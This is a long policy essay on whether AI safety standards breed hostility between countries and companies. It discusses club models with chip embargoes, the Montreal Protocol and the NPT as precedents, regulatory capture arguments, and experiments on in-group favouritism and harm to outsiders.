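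Now suppose that each member of a club withholds chips and market access worth 1 a year from any state outside. If there are *m* members already, joining is worth 3 + *m*. The state would stay out of a club of four but join a club of eight. Such a club has trouble getting started but may then grow quickly, so it matters who founds it. Belfield's chip agreement would need only a few founders, because the companies that control the supply of advanced AI chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

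More generally, the state joins if

*B* + *q*(1 − *r*)*mt* + *S* > *C*

*B* is what the state gains from its own precautions, *t* is what each member withholds from outsiders, and *C* is the cost of complying. A simple tariff model can leave out the other three terms. *S* is any payment the members make to a state that joins. *r* is the share of its loss that an outsider can replace from other suppliers or by its own production. *q* is the probability that members will lift the restrictions if the state complies.

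With nine members and no complications, joining is worth 3 + 9 = 12, so the state joins. If it can replace half of what the members withhold, joining is worth only 7.5 and it stays out, though a payment of 3 would get it to join. If it believes the members will never lift the restrictions, joining is worth 3, the same as without a club. In that case, a harsher embargo makes the state poorer without giving it a reason to be more careful.

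### The Montreal Protocol

Supporters of clubs most like to cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs and halons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The parties agreed to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them as well. They then restricted goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

The treaty lifted these trade restrictions for a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying fully and had provided the data to show it. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, reduced its use of CFCs on the treaty's schedule, partly to protect its exports. In the terms of the example, *q* was high. A government knew what it had to do and could reasonably expect the restrictions to end once it had complied.

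Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but that did not satisfy China and India, which expected far more of their people to own refrigerators soon. They wanted richer countries, which had done most of the damage, to pay for the change. In London in 1990, the parties set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and the parties promised to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

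The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). But the treaty had other advantages that make the effect of the restrictions hard to measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that reducing CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that the United States would come out ahead even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. For the richest countries, *B* was already larger than *C*, so they were less tempted to free ride than they are with carbon emissions. The penalties and payments were needed mainly to bring in the other countries.

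### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) also rewarded restraint, by offering states that gave up nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, subject to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and no other country could join the group, whatever it did later. India refused to sign and has complained ever since that the treaty discriminates.

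In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group adopted a general rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India could not meet this condition without putting its weapons programme under inspection.

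India managed without the embargoed supplies by building reactors based on the Canadian design, training its own engineers and using its own uranium, though this was slow and expensive. In 1998 it tested nuclear weapons openly. The embargo did hurt, and by 2008 a uranium shortage had left many Indian reactors running at around half capacity, but in 34 years it had not persuaded India to give up the bomb. To join, India would have had to abandon weapons that its governments thought essential to its security, with a nuclear-armed China on one border and Pakistan on another.

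The club eventually changed its terms. In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear cooperation because it wanted a partner in Asia and a customer for reactors. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed outside inspection. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver on these terms, and India began buying uranium abroad without signing the treaty.

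Supporters of the waiver can say that inspections covered more of India's nuclear industry after 2008 than before. Critics say that India got most of the benefits of membership by holding out until it was too important to exclude. Both may be right. India accepted many conditions once the suppliers offered ones it could meet, but other governments could see that the suppliers had relaxed their conditions for a powerful outsider.

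An unequal club can still attract wide membership. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never have. Most members had no weapons programme to give up, and many wanted to be sure that their neighbours had none either. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Belfield models his chip agreement on the NPT and acknowledges that it might attract the same complaint, that it unfairly allows some to have a dangerous capability and forbids it to others.

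The comparison between the two treaties also has limits. India had much more to lose by accepting the NPT than by giving up CFCs, because nuclear weapons can deter an invasion. Still, it is striking that India refused the NPT for decades but joined the ozone treaty within five years. It could qualify for the ozone treaty without accepting a permanently lower status, richer countries paid, and substitutes for the banned chemicals were being developed.

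### Could China qualify?

AI clubs could easily offer some outsiders terms they can meet. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips and lacked effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. Both countries might resent the conditions, but they could meet them by passing laws and admitting inspectors, without becoming democracies.

China's position looks more like India's before 2005. Amodei's coalition requires members to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties, which the Chinese Communist Party would probably see as a threat to its rule. Belfield's certification is less demanding, and he notes that it would give China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing export controls don't. Yet he thinks the agency that sets the safeguards would more likely begin without China. The Chinese government would then have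 to trust an agency made up of its rivals to certify it fairly, so *q* would be low even if the written rules were open to all.

In October 2026, Goldstein and Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. This approach keeps the penalty that a club needs but avoids the permanent ranking that India rejected. The United States would have to drop the threat once China agreed, or China would have no reason to agree.

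China's state-run Global Times described the plan in Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* similarly described the June coalition as democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci accepted that the arguments for export controls might be sound and objected mainly to putting them before an offer to cooperate.

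These reactions are a problem for the club view only if they change what China does. A government that expects to gain from joining can put up with insults. But harsh language may change its estimate of *q*, because officials who describe a government as an existential danger will find it awkward to sell that government chips later, however well it complies.

### Who would pay?

Nobody has proposed an AI fund nearly as specific as the one that brought India into the Montreal Protocol. Amodei hopes that cooperation on useful applications will bring the benefits of AI to developing countries, but he doesn't say how much money to provide or which countries would pay. Belfield wants his proposed international agency to promote access and benefit-sharing alongside safety. A poorer state weighing the cost of new regulators against a general promise of benefits may reasonably wait for a firmer offer.

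The penalties also cost members money. In Nordhaus's model the penalty is a tariff, which brings in revenue, whereas a chip embargo costs the seller its sales. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that separating the semiconductor industry from China would hurt American companies and those of close partners, especially Taiwan. Members therefore have a motive to enforce the embargo loosely, and China can strengthen that motive by retaliating.

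The Trump administration relaxed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Franklin (2026) says it did so mainly to keep America's share of the chip market and to calm a dispute in which China had restricted exports of rare-earth metals. The administration did not ask China to improve its safety standards in return. If Franklin's reading is correct, the United States gave up some of the leverage that a safety club would need and got trade concessions for it.

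### Are there substitutes?

A substitute can help a club or weaken it, depending on what it replaces. The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, and substitutes for them helped the protocol by making compliance cheap. India, however, weakened the nuclear club by building its own reactors to replace what the club withheld.

The chips themselves have few substitutes. Belfield calls their supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state can't stockpile enough to last. In 2024, Belfield judged that smuggling was fairly small in scale and that China was years if not decades away from a complete supply chain of its own. In its essay on American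 and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic likewise credits export controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power.

But states want chips for what they can do with them, and there are other ways to get the same results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models in some respects and at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei concluded that the controls had become even more important. That follows if the controls are meant to keep democracies ahead, but if they are meant to get China to adopt a safety standard, DeepSeek's success weakens them, because an outsider that can do more with fewer chips loses less by staying out. Belfield admits that the embargo itself encourages that kind of progress.

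Other countries may not need to build their own AI. McFaul, a political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, expects that developing countries which rely on Chinese goods and investment will refuse to divide into blocs. If Chinese companies offer them cheaper AI models, he writes, American lectures about communism "will fall on deaf ears", especially if the United States offers no alternative. A government that only wants to use AI could then ignore the club. A government that wants to train frontier models still needs the chips, so an embargo puts the most pressure on the few states whose developers pose the greatest risk. Of those states, China is the most able to develop its own chips.

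AI is in a worse position than the ozone treaty was on the other kind of substitute, because no company has announced that in five years it will sell an equally useful replacement for dangerous AI. Some precautions are cheap, perhaps including classifiers at 5 per cent of running costs. A limit on the pace of development is much more demanding, because a developer that accepts it gives up capabilities its competitors may go on to build. On Nordhaus's figures, small penalties stop working for demands of that sort.

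### Markets in place of chips

Franklin doubts the wider strategy that the entente belongs to. He argues that if the United States reached the most powerful AI first, China would have nothing to gain by stopping and would probably speed up to try to close the gap. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

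But Franklin still favors attaching conditions to a benefit, in this case market access. He suggests that "middle powers" such as Britain and the countries of the European Union make rules for every model that operates in their territory, including requirements to disclose safety practices and report incidents. American and Chinese companies would have to comply to reach customers there, whatever their own governments thought. This would be a club for companies, and a developer could qualify by its conduct alone.

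Relying on market access would avoid several of the difficulties with chips. A Chinese company could publish its safety practices without any change to China's political system, and regulators could restore its access as soon as it did. The middle powers would not depend on the United States to maintain an embargo. But they would have to be willing to go without a model if its developer refused their conditions. If a leading company withdrew, businesses in those countries would lose a tool that foreign competitors still had, and would press their governments to readmit the company on easier terms. Market access also gives regulators no leverage over a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own use or for its government, and such models may pose some of the greatest dangers.

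## The view that rivalry comes first and standards serve it

The third view holds that companies compete for customers and governments for power, and that each supports the safety standards that help it compete. People who hold this view expect that changing a standard's moral tone would do little to reduce rivalry or resentment. Even if signatories stopped calling outsiders irresponsible, they would still want to beat their rivals, and outsiders would still resent whatever the standard kept from them.

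### Rules that cost a rival more

A company that wants to get rid of a competitor can cut prices until the competitor gives up, but it loses money in the meantime and may never earn it back. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that it is often cheaper to raise the competitor's costs. A competitor with higher costs soon sells less, so the company can raise its own prices or take customers even if the competitor stays in the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

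Suppose two AI developers sell the same service at $10 a unit, and each unit costs $6 to supply. The large developer sells 100 million units a year and makes a profit of $400 million. The small one sells 5 million and makes $20 million. A new safety standard then requires every developer to spend $25 million a year on tests and audits. That comes to 25 cents a unit for the large developer and $5 a unit for the small one, which now loses $5 million a year and closes.

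If all its customers move to the large developer, the large developer makes $420 million before paying for the tests and $395 million afterwards, slightly less than before the standard. But with one fewer competitor it can probably charge more, and another 5 cents a unit would bring in $5.25 million, which would leave it better off than without the standard.

Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that early work on this strategy mostly concerned costs that rise with each unit sold. Much safety testing is a fixed cost, because a developer has to test a model once however many people use it. The large developer, however, doesn't always gain from its competitor's higher costs. Salop and Scheffman's economic model implies that it gains nothing if customers would leave at the smallest price rise, perhaps for a free AI model they can download.

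Who has to comply also matters. If the standard covered only developers with revenue above $500 million, the small company would pay nothing and the large one would have put itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this point in a dispute with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry steers regulation to its own benefit. Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or a certain spend on training, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. That is a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for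 companies just above the threshold.

A standard can also favour large companies and still be worth having. Kahn compares AI with restaurants in San Francisco, where big chains probably find safety rules easier to follow, yet more than 3,000 restaurants compete and diners are better off with the rules. Salop and Scheffman say that higher costs usually leave customers worse off, but may not if the rule makes people want the product more. People who distrust AI, for example, might buy more of it if they knew someone had tested it. So a developer's profit from a safety standard doesn't prove that the standard is useless, or even that the developer supported it for the money.

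### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained why rules backed out of self-interest also attract sincere supporters. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might get rid of expensive ones. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they face no legal competition on Sundays. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

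The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, applies the theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A researcher who fears an engineered epidemic and a developer who wants fewer competitors could both support compulsory licences for frontier models. We couldn't infer the developer's motives from the researcher's sincerity, and the researcher could still be right about epidemics whatever those motives were.

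But moral language matters more in Yandle's theory than the third view suggests. He thought such schemes worked best when they addressed a serious public concern. Without the Baptists, the bootleggers would have to ask openly for a law that protected them. A calmer moral tone might therefore stop some standards from passing, even if companies wanted them as much as before.

The theory is also hard to refute. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a critic can almost always find a bootlegger. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called his original theory "perhaps novel but crude". Applying it to AI requires evidence that companies seek costly rules, but the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.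 These are opinions about companies' influence rather than evidence of what companies did, but they suggest that a developer is more likely to fight a safety rule than to use one against its competitors.

### Which standards states prefer

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by competition for power, expect states to behave in much the same way. Suppose the United States and China each prefer their own AI standard, but both would gain more from sharing either one than from keeping separate standards. A shared American standard is worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, a shared Chinese standard is worth 2 to the United States and 4 to China, and separate standards are worth 1 to each.

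Now suppose American companies are so far ahead that separate standards are worth 3 to the United States. It will refuse the Chinese standard, which is worth only 2 to it, while China still does better by accepting the American one. If China catches up and separate standards become worth 3 to it too, each country will refuse the other's standard and keep its own. These outcomes are the same whether or not either government calls the other irresponsible.

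Governments tend to defend principles that suit them. The United States, which leads in advanced chips, has preferred export controls and voluntary agreements with allies to binding limits on frontier models, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). China's representative at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, Wu Zhaohui, insisted that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. That principle suits a country whose access to chips is under threat, though it may also be fair.

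Two Chinese academics, Li and Li (2024), made the realist argument directly in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily. They wrote that competition over AI safety rules reflects a wider rivalry between an established power and a rising one. They said China had stayed out of Western-led AI coalitions to keep its distance from Western efforts to set global norms, not because it didn't care about safety. Because the article appeared in a state newspaper, it is better evidence of how China wants others to see its choices than of why it made them.

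The same article mentions that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was among the 16 companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, while China's government remained outside the network of testing institutes launched there. Zhipu's participation fits this view less well, because if standards simply followed the rivalry between the two countries, Zhipu should have stayed out too.

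### Rivalry as an argument against safety rules

Companies can also use rivalry between nations to avoid rules at home. In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions on its AI Action Plan. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, read submissions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon and found that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said state AI laws could undermine national security. Google described a global competition in AI and wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

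OpenAI's submission, from its policy chief, Lehane (2025), opens by quoting a Trump executive order about America's "global dominance". It proposed shielding companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they voluntarily let federal officials review their models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). OpenAI thus used competition with China as a reason to replace enforceable state rules with voluntary federal review.

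Abiri quotes the submissions to illustrate an argument and doesn't count how often each company made it. Anthropic's submission is a mixed case. Anthropic wrote about American dominance and about authoritarian governments trying to attract American AI companies, but it linked that danger to a shortage of energy, not to safety rules. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. So companies can also use the rivalry with China to argue for safety testing.

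Some companies were keener on restrictions that fell on others. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI asked the government to consider banning models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and called DeepSeek's R1 model "insecure". OpenAI also suggested a global ban on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. According to Fortune (2025), Google accepted the security aims of an American rule on chip exports but complained that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Both companies may have sincerely believed what they wrote, but restricting competitors and easing the rules on themselves would also serve their commercial interests.

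Timing is better evidence of a pretext. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek's success to support policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of DeepSeek. OpenAI, for example, asked the government to declare that training models on copyrighted work is legal, arguing that Chinese developers would not respect American copyright. DeepSeek's success may have made the case for these policies more persuasive, but it can't have been the companies' original reason for wanting them.

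National interest is also used in this way outside the submissions. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles for tactics that help companies capture regulation and for the arguments used to justify them. National interest was among the three most common arguments, along with the claims that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15 articles). The choice of articles may have affected these results, since 25 came from a collection made by researchers already interested in capture. Deciding what counted as a tactic was also difficult. The two readers of each article agreed completely on the tactics in only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their differences.

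Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer even after counting the dangers of going fast. Abiri disputes all three. Against the first, he notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. He concludes that people keep making the argument because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That doesn't quite follow, because people can sincerely believe a bad argument.

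He sees a narrower version of the same thing in China, whose final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, since Chinese officials deliberate in private.

Sacks used the argument again in August 2026, writing that a federal AI agency would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replied that some of China's AI laws, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones.

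### What would tell the views apart

If states use standards to pursue existing rivalries, they should form the same blocs even when nobody mentions safety. Pax Silica fits that prediction. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) describes its purpose as securing supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. If the moral view is right, the blocs should instead separate those who accept a rule about safe AI from those who reject it. If the club view is right, a country should be able to join a bloc by meeting its conditions.

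Britain has cooperated closely with the United States on AI testing, but this did not guarantee it access to American models. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and the British government later began to assess how much harm losing access could do, according to press reports that Kahn summarises. Realists would expect an ally that depends on another country's technology to be vulnerable. But the administration may have had a safety reason for restricting access, and nobody had promised Britain access in return for its cooperation.

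The views also differ on what happens when a standard becomes inconvenient. We would expect people with strong moral convictions to keep to it even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and a company that adopted it for advantage to drop it. In 2018 Google promised not to use AI for weapons. By February 2025 it had quietly abandoned the promise and was arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Abiri interprets this change as a move towards American security priorities. Google's executives may have changed their minds about what was right, but the change is also consistent with the promise having been public relations from the start.

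Yandle would expect laws to last longer than promises like Google's, because the laws' supporters fought hard to get them and will fight to keep them. Support weakens when technology or prices change, as he thought had happened with AT&T's telephone monopoly when satellites and computers created businesses that its protected status kept it from entering. A similar change could reveal why a large AI developer supports expensive safety tests. If the tests became cheap enough for small competitors, a developer that wanted safer AI would be pleased, but one that wanted fewer competitors would lose interest or start asking for harder tests.

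The third view also predicts that outsiders will react in the same way to two standards that withhold the same things from them, even if one is written in moral language and the other in technical language. China's complaint about the San Francisco Declaration suggests that exclusion is enough to cause a protest, but it does not show whether China would have reacted more strongly if the signatories had also accused it of recklessness.

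### When people believe the pretext

Even if a company invokes China only to avoid a state law, the people who hear the argument may take it seriously. Abiri argues that talk of national security turns policy questions with several reasonable answers into questions of survival, so that leniency towards AI companies looks like the only patriotic choice. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. By then the companies couldn't have withdrawn the argument, because politicians in both parties were making it themselves.

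This could make a conflict harder to end. Officials would find it awkward to make a deal with a country they had called an enemy, even if the companies that first used the word had switched to another argument. The other government might also respond in kind, as critics of race rhetoric warn.

Defenders of the third view can point out that leaders have changed course when it suited them, as the Trump administration did over H200 chip sales to China. But Nvidia had a strong financial reason to lobby for those sales. An agreement to limit how fast developers improve their models would have no such corporate backer, so a hostile public might be enough to stop it. Showing that this had happened would require evidence that officials privately thought an agreement was good for their country but rejected it because of how it would look. Such evidence tends to come from memoirs and archives, many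 years later.

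## What experiments show about shared morals and hostility to outsiders

Psychologists can test one point on which the three views disagree: whether people will harm outsiders just because the outsiders have different morals. This is hard to tell from real conflicts, because people often help their own side and hurt the other by the same act. A soldier who defends his town by shelling the attackers may love the town, hate the attackers, or both. Researchers have therefore designed games in which players can help their own group without hurting anyone, and counted how many choose to hurt the other group anyway.

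### When harm is optional

*“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced the game that most of this research uses. Each player belongs to one of two groups and receives some money, which she can keep or contribute to one of two pools. Both pools help her group at a cost to herself, but one also takes money from the other group. A player who chooses the harmful pool when a harmless one is available probably wants the other group to have less, unless she has misunderstood the rules.

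The researchers compared this with an older game in which the harmful pool was the only way for players to help their group. Contributions to that pool were about 30 per cent in the older game and about 6 per cent when players had the harmless alternative, though total contributions went up (Weisel and Böhm, 2015, *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*). Most of the apparent aggression in the older game therefore seems to have come from people who wanted to help their group and had no other way to do it. When Halevy and colleagues let some groups talk before playing, members gave more to one another but did no more harm to outsiders.

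### Football fans

The players in those games belonged to groups that meant nothing to them. Weisel and Böhm wanted to know whether people with real rivals would be as restrained, so they recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, mostly through fan websites. Each fan was given €40 and placed in a group of three who supported the same club. Fans could keep the money or contribute it, in which case each group member, including the contributor, received €20. Contributing therefore left a fan €20 worse off and each of the other two €20 better off.

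Each fan played one of three games against another group of three. In the forced-harm game, every contribution also took €20 from each opponent. In the optional-harm game, a contributor could choose whether to take that money from the opponents. In the optional-help game, which was new, a contributor could leave the opponents alone or give each of them €20, at no extra cost to himself or his group.

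If all six players chose the harmful pool, their contributions would cancel out and everyone would get nothing. Each would get €60 if all six helped only their own group, and €120 if all six helped both groups. The researchers drew six participants at random and paid them according to the decisions.

They varied the rivalry by changing the opponents. A Dortmund fan might face other Dortmund fans, fans of Cologne (a club with no special rivalry with Dortmund), or fans of Schalke, Dortmund's historic rival.

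In the forced-harm game, 58 per cent of fans contributed, compared with 83 per cent in the other two games. When harm was optional, 23 per cent chose it, far more than in the earlier laboratory games. The fans were no more willing to harm historic rivals than to harm supporters of their own club, so hatred of a rival can't explain much of this harm. But the study had only about 44 people for each combination of game and opponent, and could have missed a moderate difference.

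Rivalry mattered more when the fans could help their opponents. Of those who faced historic rivals in the optional-help game, 60 per cent helped their own group but withheld free help from the rivals. Weisel and Böhm count this as "outgroup hate" too. Strictly speaking it is favouritism, because the rivals lost nothing they already had, but it is spiteful to withhold help that is free to give.

### Supporters of political parties

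Football clubs don't differ much in morals, so Weisel and Böhm ran the same games with 1,550 students who supported one of four mainstream German parties. Each student faced supporters of their own party, a usual coalition partner, a mainstream rival, or the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The researchers checked that mainstream supporters saw the NPD as morally different from themselves. They had also planned to include the Left party, but dropped it because the students did not see it that way.

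Again, more people contributed when they didn't have to harm anyone (68 per cent) than when they did (36 per cent). The table shows how contributors treated each kind of opponent. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the coefficients of Weisel and Böhm's statistical model.

| Party the opponents supported | Contributors who harmed them when harm was optional | Contributors who withheld free help |
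|---|---|---|
| The same party | 11% | 15% |
| A usual coalition partner | 11% | 29% |
| A mainstream rival | 17% | 33% |
| The NPD | 49% | 85% |

The difference between 11 and 17 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the increase to 49 per cent could not. People were generally reluctant to do active harm, but much less so when they faced a group they saw as morally opposed to them. Even then, about half of the contributors did not harm the NPD supporters.

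This is the best behavioural evidence that moral opposition leads to hostility, but it depends on a single party, the NPD, which differed from the mainstream parties in more than its morals. Some students may have feared what NPD supporters would do with power, and thought that taking their money would protect other people. The researchers also excluded the 14 NPD supporters who answered the invitation, so we don't know how condemned people treat those who condemn them. That evidence would help predict how a developer that has been called irresponsible would treat its critics.

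### What people feel about those who break a moral norm

*Lessons from Morality-Based Social Identity* (Parker and Janoff-Bulman, 2013) reports three studies of people's emotions towards their own group and an opposing one. The studies compared groups based on moral convictions, such as opposing sides on abortion, with groups based on a university or a sports club. Members of the moral groups felt more negatively about the opposing group and less positively about their own. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people hate outsiders because they love their own group. But someone may feel disgust at another group and still leave its money alone, as half of the contributors did with the NPD.

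Health norms are closer to safety standards than abortion is, because governments often introduce them as practical advice. *Moralized Health-Related Persuasion Undermines Social Cohesion* (Täuber, 2018) reports four studies of attitudes to smokers, overweight people and people with unhealthy lifestyles, with 1,568 participants in total. Participants who saw health as a moral obligation were more likely to attribute bad traits to people who fell short of it. That stigma was associated with less solidarity and more support for treating the stigmatized people unequally.

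Täuber draws on earlier research that found people moralise a behaviour more readily if they think it is under a person's control and harms others. Skipping a safety test meets both conditions. But surveys of this kind can't show whether the moral judgement or the dislike came first. Someone who already looks down on smokers may find it convenient to believe that smoking is wrong, and a company that already dislikes a competitor may find it convenient to believe that skipping an audit is wrong.

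### Groups with no past

Testing whether shared morals alone can cause hostility requires groups that have never met. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (2023) reports three experiments of this kind. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their predictions and methods before collecting data. Each player belonged to a group of four, faced another group of four, and divided 10 units among four options. The table shows what one unit produced under each option.

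| Use of one unit | The player receives | Her group receives in total | The other group receives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Help her own group | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Help her own group and harm the other | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Help both groups | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Each unit a player puts into the harmful option gives the four members of her group 0.5 each, or 2 in total, the same as the harmless option. It also takes 0.25 from each of the four outsiders. A player who cares only about her own group has no reason to prefer either option, but one who wants her group to be as far ahead as possible will choose the harmful one, because it widens the gap by 3 per unit instead of 2. If she puts all 10 units into it, her group gains 20 and the other group loses 10.

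Helping both groups produces the most in total, 3.2, but the player's own group gets 1.6 instead of 2.0. Players in the optional-harm game couldn't choose to help both groups, so some who would have liked to may have settled for helping their own.

In the largest of the three experiments, with 396 people, some participants answered a questionnaire about their moral beliefs. The researchers then told them that their group judged right and wrong by similar criteria and that the other group used different ones. The others chose between paintings and were told that their group shared their taste in art. The researchers ignored all the answers when they formed the groups. Compared with the art groups, the moral groups kept less for themselves, gave more to their own side and to the option that helped everyone, and gave less to the harmful option.

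However, only the moral groups had answered questions about right and wrong, and the questions themselves may have made people more generous. In the replication, with 350 people in Britain, everyone answered the moral questionnaire, and the players could win cash instead of lottery tickets. None of the differences in behaviour was large enough to rule out chance. The moral groups put an average of 0.97 of their 10 units into harm, and the art groups put in 1.01. The moral groups still gave more to the option that helped everyone, 4.17 units compared with 3.52. A pilot with 129 students had also found no clear differences.

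Taken together, the three experiments found that people in the moral groups cooperated slightly more with everyone and showed no added hostility. The game's rules were hard to follow, and the researchers excluded 176 of the 526 people who completed the replication because they failed too many questions about the rules. The exclusions make the results cleaner but limit them to people who understood the game.

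The participants' opinions changed more than their behaviour. In the replication, members of the moral groups rated their own side 18.6 points warmer than the other side on a 100-point scale, about twice the gap in the art groups. They trusted their own side more and the outsiders a little less. The researchers suggest that people may have suppressed these biases because real money was at stake. A difference in trust could still matter between companies, because a developer that believes a fellow signatory's test results and doubts an outsider's might shut the outsider out of useful work without wanting to hurt it.

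### History or threat?

The German students knew what the NPD stood for and had probably argued about it for years, while members of the artificial groups in *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* knew only that some strangers used "different criteria". Both results make sense if past conflict caused the hostility and the moral disagreement merely accompanied it.

But past conflict can't be the whole explanation. Dortmund and Schalke have a long history of conflict too, and their fans were no more willing to harm each other than to harm their own. Weisel and Böhm describe an earlier laboratory experiment that gave groups an artificial history of conflict by making them play several rounds with only the harmful pool available. When a harmless pool became available, players still preferred it.

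The researchers who created the artificial groups suggest that moral difference leads to hostility only when it comes with some kind of threat. People who disagree about abortion can't both have the law they want, so each side's success threatens the other's idea of a decent society. Groups that merely use different criteria may never interfere with each other. On this account, the NPD provoked harm because the students thought its supporters endangered something important, whereas Schalke threatens little beyond Dortmund's league position.

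Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues tested the effect of threat more directly in *Parochial reciprocity* (2023). They gave 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party 100 units each and put them in groups of three to play a version of the optional-harm game against Republicans. The Republicans knew that any harm they chose had only a 50 per cent chance of taking effect. Each Democrat made one decision for the case in which the Republicans' harm would take effect and another for the case in which it would not.

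The Democrats spent 22 per cent of their money on harm when the threat was real and 17 per cent when it was not. Those who expected the Republicans to attack did more harm, but only when an attack could succeed. When the threat was real, the researchers' model predicts about 20 units of harm from someone who expected relatively little aggression and 25 from someone who expected a lot. Columbus and colleagues call this pattern parochial reciprocity, meaning people retaliate on behalf of their group, sometimes before anyone has attacked it.

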